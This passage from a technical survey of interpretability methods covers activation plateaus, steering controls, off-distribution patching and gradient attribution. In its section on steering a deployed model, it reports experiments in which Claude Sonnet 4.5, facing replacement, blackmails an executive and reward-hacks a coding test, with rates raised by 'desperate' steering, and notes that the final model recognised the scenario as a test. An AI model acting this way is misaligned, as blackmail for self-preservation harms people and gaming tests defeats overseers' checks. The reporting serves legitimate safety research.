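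They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated its activations.

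Plateaus build up over the layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, froze parts of GPT-2 Large at their average output while they moved an early activation from one prompt's value to another's. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention layers made little difference. Perturbing a late layer should therefore produce a less pronounced plateau than perturbing an early one. Heimersheim co-authored all these studies, so the finding would benefit from replication by an unconnected group.

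### Reading a null result

Because of plateaus, a null result at one size shows only that the perturbation was too small to change the output. Suppose the output starts to change at 30° for direction A and at 45° for direction B. A researcher who tested only 20° could conclude that neither direction matters, and one who tested only 40° could conclude that only A does. At 80° both may have equally large effects, so a researcher who tested only that angle could conclude that the two are equivalent. Testing many angles would reveal both thresholds.

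A sweep, especially one for steering, also needs to cover sizes at which the perturbation starts to do general damage. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a size at which the behaviour flips, a useful range above it, and a size at which the text collapses. Not every behaviour follows this pattern. In the 35-billion-parameter model, a vector for eagerness to use tools made performance worse at intermediate sizes and produced a new, stable behaviour at larger ones. Vectors for persistence and risk calibration suppressed the model's usual behaviour at every size without producing a new one. Some damage begins even at small sizes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that a model's overall performance is best with no steering and gets worse in both directions.

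The score should therefore distinguish a change in behaviour from a loss of ability. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this for models deciding whether to act, using two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, F the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

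d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, and c measures how reluctant it is to act. If steering raises the hit rate H from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate F from 20% to 40%, d′ stays at 1.10 while c falls from 0.29 to −0.29. The model acts more readily but still distinguishes the cases equally well. If H and F both became 60%, d′ would be zero. For one of the models in the paper, the researchers found no steering strength in the range they tested that kept d′ stable.

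Steering can raise the logit difference on some examples and lower it on others, and these effects can cancel out in an average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of examples in which steering lowers the logit difference it should raise. Testing many sizes and picking the best creates another risk, because the best result will be partly due to chance. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* includes a check in which the direction and size are chosen on half the examples and the effect is measured on the other half.

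### Control directions

Any sufficiently large push changes the output, so the effect of a direction means little without a comparison. Researchers use several kinds of control direction:

| Control | How researchers construct it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw a vector with every direction equally likely | Mostly points where activations seldom vary |
| Covariance-matched random | Subtract two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations | Real activations are more clustered than these |
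| Difference of real activations | Subtract the activations on two other inputs | Contains a mixture of real features |
| Principal component | Find the directions along which activations vary most | May partly coincide with a feature |

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the first three at a middle layer of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of text. Isotropic random directions changed the output less than covariance-matched ones, so they are a weak control. All the sparse autoencoder features they tested had larger effects than isotropic random directions. Some also had larger effects than covariance-matched directions, while others had smaller ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at a time.

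They also found a flaw in an earlier control. Heimersheim and Mendel had pushed each activation a towards a target activation t, so their direction was t − a, which contains the negative of the original. Moving a fraction k of the way gives

a + k(t − a) = (1 − k)a + kt

At k = 0.5, the perturbation removes half of the original activation a, so it erases existing information as well as adding new information. A push along an unrelated direction only adds information. When Lee and Heimersheim replaced t − a with the difference between two other activations, the output changed less, for both real and random activations. Directions of the form t − a are therefore an unfair baseline for a feature direction that doesn't involve subtracting the original activation.

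The flaw casts doubt on one of Heimersheim and Mendel's main findings, that pushes towards real activations change the output sooner than pushes towards covariance-matched random ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap over 1,000 pushes of each kind. On average, the output changed fastest at a distance of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones, but these directions also contained the negative of the original activation. With Lee and Heimersheim's corrected directions, pushes towards real and covariance-matched random activations had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report expressing less confidence in the finding.

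The −a term in t − a may not explain the whole gap, because both directions that Heimersheim and Mendel compared included it. They also saw the gap when they rotated the activation, where the −a term cancels out because t − a and t have the same component perpendicular to a. Rotating by an angle α also shrinks the original activation by the same factor, cos α, whatever the direction. Rotation is therefore a fairer way to compare directions that contain different amounts of the original.

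### Single directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared perturbations along single directions with perturbations along mixtures of those directions, to test a theory about how networks store information. Many researchers believe that language models use superposition, meaning that they represent more features than an activation has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces weak false signals along others. In theory, a network computing with such features has to suppress the false signals while still responding to real ones. It should therefore respond more readily to a perturbation along one feature direction than to an equally large perturbation divided between two.

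The researchers constructed 33 contrastive directions by subtracting average activations on matched prompts. For gender, they used pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Other directions represented wealth, tense, natural languages and programming languages. They rotated the last token's activation after layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the model, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the less responsive direction's maximum distance.

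They then rotated the activation towards mixtures of two directions, cos(φ) · d₁ + sin(φ) · d₂, after making the two perpendicular to each other and to the activation. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the single directions and α(φ) is the angle for a mixture, they fit the exponent p in

(sin α(φ) · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

When p is 2, the model responds to a mixture as readily as to the single directions, once each has been scaled by its own sensitivity. When p is above 2, mixtures need a larger rotation. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula simplifies to

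sin α(45°) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁

If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture also breaks it at 30° when p = 2, at 31.5° when p = 2.3, and at 45° as p approaches infinity. An exponent of 2.3 instead of 2 therefore raises the angle by only 1.5°.

| Direction type | Median p | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
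| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Isotropic random | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

MELBO searches for directions that change later activations as much as possible, without labelled prompts. Its interval barely excludes 2, so the evidence for it is weaker than for contrastive directions and autoencoder features. Random differences are the closest control for the contrastive directions because they also average about 30 differences between real activations, but the paired texts share no concept.

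The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the distance measure, the threshold and the source of the text, and when they repeated the experiment in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

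Nobody knows the true features of these models, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a toy network with known features. The network removes noise from its input, using 1,024 neurons to handle 4,096 to 16,384 features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features and fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from them, reaching 2.3 to 2.6 at a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They infer that contrastive directions may be imperfect approximations of features whose exponents are well above 2.3. The results are good evidence that the method can detect error correction, but they are much weaker evidence about the exponents of features in language models, because the toy network has only two layers and an activation function that strongly suppresses small signals.

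#### What an exponent above 2 implies

With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares. After scaling each axis by its sensitivity, this sum is the squared length of the change, which is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes. A quadratic response also has at most as many independent sensitivities as the activation has dimensions, so it can't favour the larger number of features that superposition requires. An exponent above 2 removes this limit and means that the model responds more to the tested directions than to their mixtures.

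Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The exponent also doesn't identify the concept a direction represents or show that the model uses that direction in a particular task, because the experiment measures only how far later activations move.

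Error correction is also an uncertain explanation for the plateaus. They could instead reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or a tendency to move unusual activations back towards the normal range. A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that their results would follow even without superposition, if the model works correctly and represents features as directions. The later measurements of mixtures are more specific but still don't identify the mechanism.

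### Steering a deployed model

Steering can test whether a direction affects behaviour that people care about. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, averaged the activations for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length.

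In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that works only for certain lists. Using the shortcut is reward hacking, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. The table gives the share of runs with each behaviour at a steering strength of 0.05.

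| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the reward hacking rate was about 5% when the "desperate" perturbation was added at a strength of −0.1 and about 70% at +0.1. The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail.

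Reversing the vector's sign is a useful control, because a vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects when added and subtracted. Testing other emotions is another control. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the increase with "desperate" isn't a general result of adding an emotion vector, or of adding one for a negative emotion. The decreases are less specific to particular emotions, because several quite different vectors produce them.

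When the researchers tested anger at a range of strengths, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then became less common. At 0.1, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which the researchers didn't count as blackmail. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate at 0.1 could have concluded that anger made the model behave better.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They steered with emotion vectors on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half as controls. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion's vector correlated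 at 0.85 with how closely that emotion's normal activation tracked the model's preferences.

This strength was ten times that in the table, and it may have damaged the model's understanding of the activities. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model steered towards "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preferences could therefore come from the model losing track of the activity, but damage alone would not explain why the two vectors moved the scores in opposite directions.

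The emotion vectors predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers, so the model may use the information only there. Steering also does not show how often the model's own activity along a vector causes the behaviour. In unsteered runs on six versions of the blackmail prompt, activity along the "desperate" vector was generally higher on the versions that led to more blackmail. This is consistent with the activity causing blackmail in unsteered runs, but the prompts could have increased both independently.

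## Checking whether the altered activation is one the model could produce

Patching, ablation and steering can all give a component an activation that it would never have in a normal run. Such an activation is off-distribution, like a photograph with patches blacked out, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never do. The main danger is that the answer changes as the researcher predicted, which seems to confirm the explanation, but changes through computations the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

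### Combining two normal activations

An activation can be off-distribution even if every number in it comes from a normal run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each number is within its normal range.

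Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where each number can vary independently of the others. The numbers in a real activation are usually correlated, so patching enough single neurons will probably produce some abnormal combinations.

They also measured the problem in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for three common methods: mean-difference patching (adding the difference between the average activations in two conditions), replacement with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). They compared the altered activations with normal ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations.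 This shows that the methods produce off-distribution activations, but not that any published conclusion based on them is wrong.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence from the normal activations is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers don't use. A later layer might also respond only to the sign of a number, in which case raising it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if it has never been that high before. Activation plateaus suggest that many other small changes have only a slight effect.

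Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output after the intervention. In their example, three ReLU units each compute a number from a four-number activation, and the input belongs to class A if the sum of the three is positive. The normal activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit computes

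ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's output rises to 0.5 while the other two stay at zero, so the network now answers A. A researcher would probably conclude that the network uses this direction to tell the classes apart, but the new answer depends entirely on a unit that no normal input activates.

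The side effects of such a change may appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, along with a number that represents the context. The patched activation still gives A when that number is 0. When it is 0.8, the same activation gives C, although none of the normal activations would.

Whether divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a direction can control a model's behaviour, it may not matter that the direction works through an unusual route, but the same result is poor evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour.

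### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers disagree about how far this problem affects patches to a learned subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can combine two directions that have no effect separately: a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but hardly varies in normal runs.

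Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching the activation for x = 1, which is (1, 0, 1), from the activation for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as replacing the third number would, without changing that number. The difference in the disconnected number between the two activations determines how far the patch moves the dormant one.

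Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP for the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its output matrix converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions have no effect on the output. For comparison, they searched for a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

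| What the patch replaces | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, or when they patch the whole activation. The residual-stream direction passes both tests, although they had to approximate its disconnected part as whatever the name mover heads do not read. When they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a patch can succeed even if the layer has learned nothing about the task. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream, and recommend searching in the residual stream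 instead.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part too. In the copying network, the third number carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along the remainder alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

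This counterexample depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length one, and the patch then gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore makes the genuine direction look better, not worse as Wu and colleagues write. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the output of this small network depends on only one direction of the hidden activation. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from misleading ones in larger networks.

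Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, while their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as 85%, so they consider the result a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that removes nearly half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues also report misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only have produced a direction that returns one particular answer.

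The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the Mary and John task, it succeeded in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too conclude that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names. They disagree mainly about the partial effect of the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and Wu and colleagues would treat good evidence of such signals as a discovery about the network's hidden structure. But even if the signals exist, they would not explain the model's normal answer, because patching the whole MLP activation moves both together and doesn't push the model towards the wrong name.

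### Pathways planted on purpose

Nobody knows the true mechanism in a real model well enough to say which successful patches used it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) get around this by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and two versions of Pythia with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

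Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can push u · x above b. Liu and Chen use four types of pathway. One consists of new units that act directly on the answer, another drives one existing neuron, and a third drives 64 existing neurons. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its normal range, so that only the combination is abnormal, as with the point (1, 1) outside the circle.

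The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They could then switch off the planted pathways to see which interventions no longer gave the predicted answer and had therefore succeeded by the wrong route.

DAS often found these routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with any of the first three types present, the planted pathway supplied most of the decision margin in 81–100% of its successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Training rewards the right answer whether it comes from the model's own mechanism or a shortcut, so a high success rate is weak evidence that DAS has found that mechanism.

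#### Distance from normal activations

The obvious check is to measure how far the altered activation is from normal ones. Liu and Chen tried two distances: the distance to the nearest normal activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They scored each by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-route success as more abnormal than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, both distances scored below chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

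Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-route successes were usually closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one. This reversal may partly reflect how sensitive they made the planted pathways, so natural hidden pathways might not show it. But the result shows that a small distance from normal activations doesn't guarantee that the model used its normal route.

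Two other measures were inconsistent. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Grant and colleagues proposed adding the abnormal part of an activation to normal activations and checking whether the output changes. That test scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

These results weaken the case for some checks already in use. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software flags patched activations that have a large Mahalanobis distance from the normal activations, and labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. A patch that works through the wrong mechanism but stays close to the normal activations would not be flagged, while a distant patch that works through the normal mechanism could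 be labelled pernicious.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. For comparison, 90% of cosine similarities between activations from different trials were between 0.997 and 1.000, so this measure can hardly reveal a change in the small part of an activation that differs between trials. The paper also reports that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several positions but affected the output at only one. This is better evidence against general damage, but the intervention could still act through an unusual route that exists only at that position.

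### Clamping later layers to their normal range

Liu and Chen's alternative is to look at what happens after the altered activation. Their test asks whether the answer still holds when later neurons cannot leave the range they have in normal runs with that answer:

1. Run the model on normal prompts and group the runs by answer.
2. For each group, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
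3. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
4. Repeat the intervention, but move any neuron outside the range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
5. Divide the loss in the answer's margin by the median margin in normal runs.

Suppose the median margin is 4, the intervention gives a logit difference of 5, and clamping reduces it to 0.5. The score is (5 − 0.5)/4, or about 1.1, so out-of-range activity added more to the logit difference than a typical normal margin. Changes that don't affect the output of later layers score zero.

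In a second version, Liu and Chen first project each later layer's activation onto a local PCA surface fitted to normal activations, and then clamp the neurons. The projection can remove an abnormal combination of neuron values even if each value is within its range. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two tasks, counting only successful interventions.

| Planted pathway | Nearest neighbour | Local PCA distance | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
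|---|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, all in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for the first three types partly result from the benchmark's design, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. The new units are always zero in normal runs, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation used to define a wrong-route success.

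The last row shows the harder test. Clamping alone scored only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Adding the projection raised this to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 for subject–verb agreement in Qwen. On the pronoun task, the two together scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so no version of the test reliably detects abnormal combinations of normal values.

Results for single configurations are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different processor, wrong-route successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

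### Evidence from unmodified models

Planted pathways can show whether a test works, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore also applied the clamping test to the original models. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models scored above 1, and none did in Qwen.

They then barred DAS from using the directions along which the activations vary most and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. If those directions contain the whole genuine signal, any success must come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction of variation excluded, this restricted search succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

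In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement scored above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded, or about 30% in both cases. On the pronoun task the share was 12–14%, from about 70 successes each time. All these cases came from patches at the final token in one late layer, which pushed normally active neurons out of range. Full patches at the same place produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates, because later layers may compensate when earlier neurons are clamped, which would make the measured loss inaccurate. The restricted search succeeded in only about 6% of attempts on subject–verb agreement, so the 30% is a share of a small number of successes.

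The low figures for standard methods cover only one kind of hidden route. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes for the first three types of pathway, but at most 2.6% for the last type, in which every neuron stayed in range. The test would therefore almost always miss a natural pathway of that type. It also misses routes through attention or other token positions, and in the two largest models it covered only every second MLP layer after the patch. Finally, the test requires a choice between a few known answers, because otherwise there is no group of normal runs with the same answer to compare with.

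### Keeping activations close to normal

Some researchers try to prevent divergence instead of detecting it. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each altered activation towards the average of normal activations with the intended properties. For example, if a patch should make the model treat the first name as the repeated one, the target is the average activation over prompts where the first name is repeated. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without reducing the success rate.

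On synthetic data, training with this penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and improved performance on new classes. But the method needs normal examples with the right combination of properties, and it penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike. Liu and Chen's results also suggest that when a patch succeeds by the wrong route, the patched activation may already be close to normal, leaving the penalty little to correct.

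Liu and Chen instead penalise abnormal activity in later layers, an approach they tested only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the first three types of pathway, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The optimiser could evidently find the model's own mechanism once the penalty discouraged use of the planted pathway. In the restricted search, where the main genuine directions were unavailable, the penalty made successes less common, but 92–100% of the remaining ones still relied on planted pathways.

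Researchers can also project an altered activation back onto the normal ones. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, the nearest point to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) on the line between the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At this point the hidden unit becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the change. However, the point is exactly halfway between two activations that the network does assign to class A. Projection also cancels the patch on the second class B activation, a patch that had worked through a unit class A normally uses. A straight line between normal activations can therefore pass through points that the network doesn't treat as normal.

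Learned models of the activations can capture more complicated shapes. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a language model's activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards normal ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the activations and steers along it. If the normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), well inside the circle, while the path along the circle passes through about (0.71, 0.71). Both methods depend on how well the learned shape matches the real one, and both constrain only the activation at the point of intervention, which can still be inconsistent with the model's other activations in the same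 run.

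## How gradient scores relate to perturbation scores

The experiments described so far change an input or activation and run the network again. Without an altered run, one backward pass from the output back through the layers gives the rate at which the output score changes with each input and activation. Several methods turn these rates into importance scores. Each score corresponds to a particular change in the input or activation, and identifying that change lets us tell when a gradient can replace a perturbation experiment.

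### Four scores based on gradients

Let f be the output score and x the input, with features x_1, x_2 and so on. The **plain gradient** score of feature i is the slope ∂f/∂x_i. In an image classifier, it represents how much a tiny change in a pixel would alter the score of a class (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017).

**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

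x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Gradient times input is a straight-line estimate of how far f would fall if x_i became zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the score therefore uses zero as the replacement value, even if the researcher never chose one. If zero stands for black, for example, a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero however much the classifier relies on it. The estimate can also be far too large. A unit computing ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.01 when x = 10.01, so setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.01, but gradient times input gives 10.01.

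The gradient and gradient times input measure different things even when the model is exactly linear. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first.

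**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

average of ∂f/∂x_i at x + z

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues introduced it because gradients can fluctuate sharply. They moved between two images that look identical to a person, and the slopes for a single pixel changed significantly on the way, although the classifier gave the right answer throughout. SmoothGrad describes the typical slope in a neighbourhood of x, and σ sets the size of that neighbourhood. The researchers got the clearest maps with a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, so their evidence shows that the maps look cleaner but not that they describe the network more accurately.

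**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline input x′, such as a black image. It moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline to x and averages the slope on the way:

(x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. For example, let f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the gradient at the input is 0 because the function is flat above 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance from the baseline,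 which gives 2 · 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the average.

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion has a similar form. When it replaces feature i with zero, the drop in output is exactly

x_i · average of ∂f/∂x_i as x_i alone goes from 0 to its value

With a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all multiply a feature's value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input x, occlusion uses the average slope as that feature alone goes from zero to its actual value, and integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the features go from zero to their actual values together.

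### Two inputs that can replace each other

The differences matter most when a network has more evidence than it needs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. In a version of their example, the output is

f(x_1, x_2) = min(x_1 + x_2, 1)

the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0.

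| Score | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a model that adds two inputs and caps the output at 1, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero because the inputs add up to 2. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it is 1 until both inputs reach 0.5 and zero after that, so each input scores 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because they average over both orders of adding the inputs, and the first input added raises the output by 1 while the second adds nothing.

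SmoothGrad's result depends on σ. The gradient is 1 only in noisy copies where the inputs add up to less than 1. This happens in about 0.02% of copies when σ is 0.2 and in 7.9% when σ is 0.5, so each input's score rises from nearly zero to 0.079.

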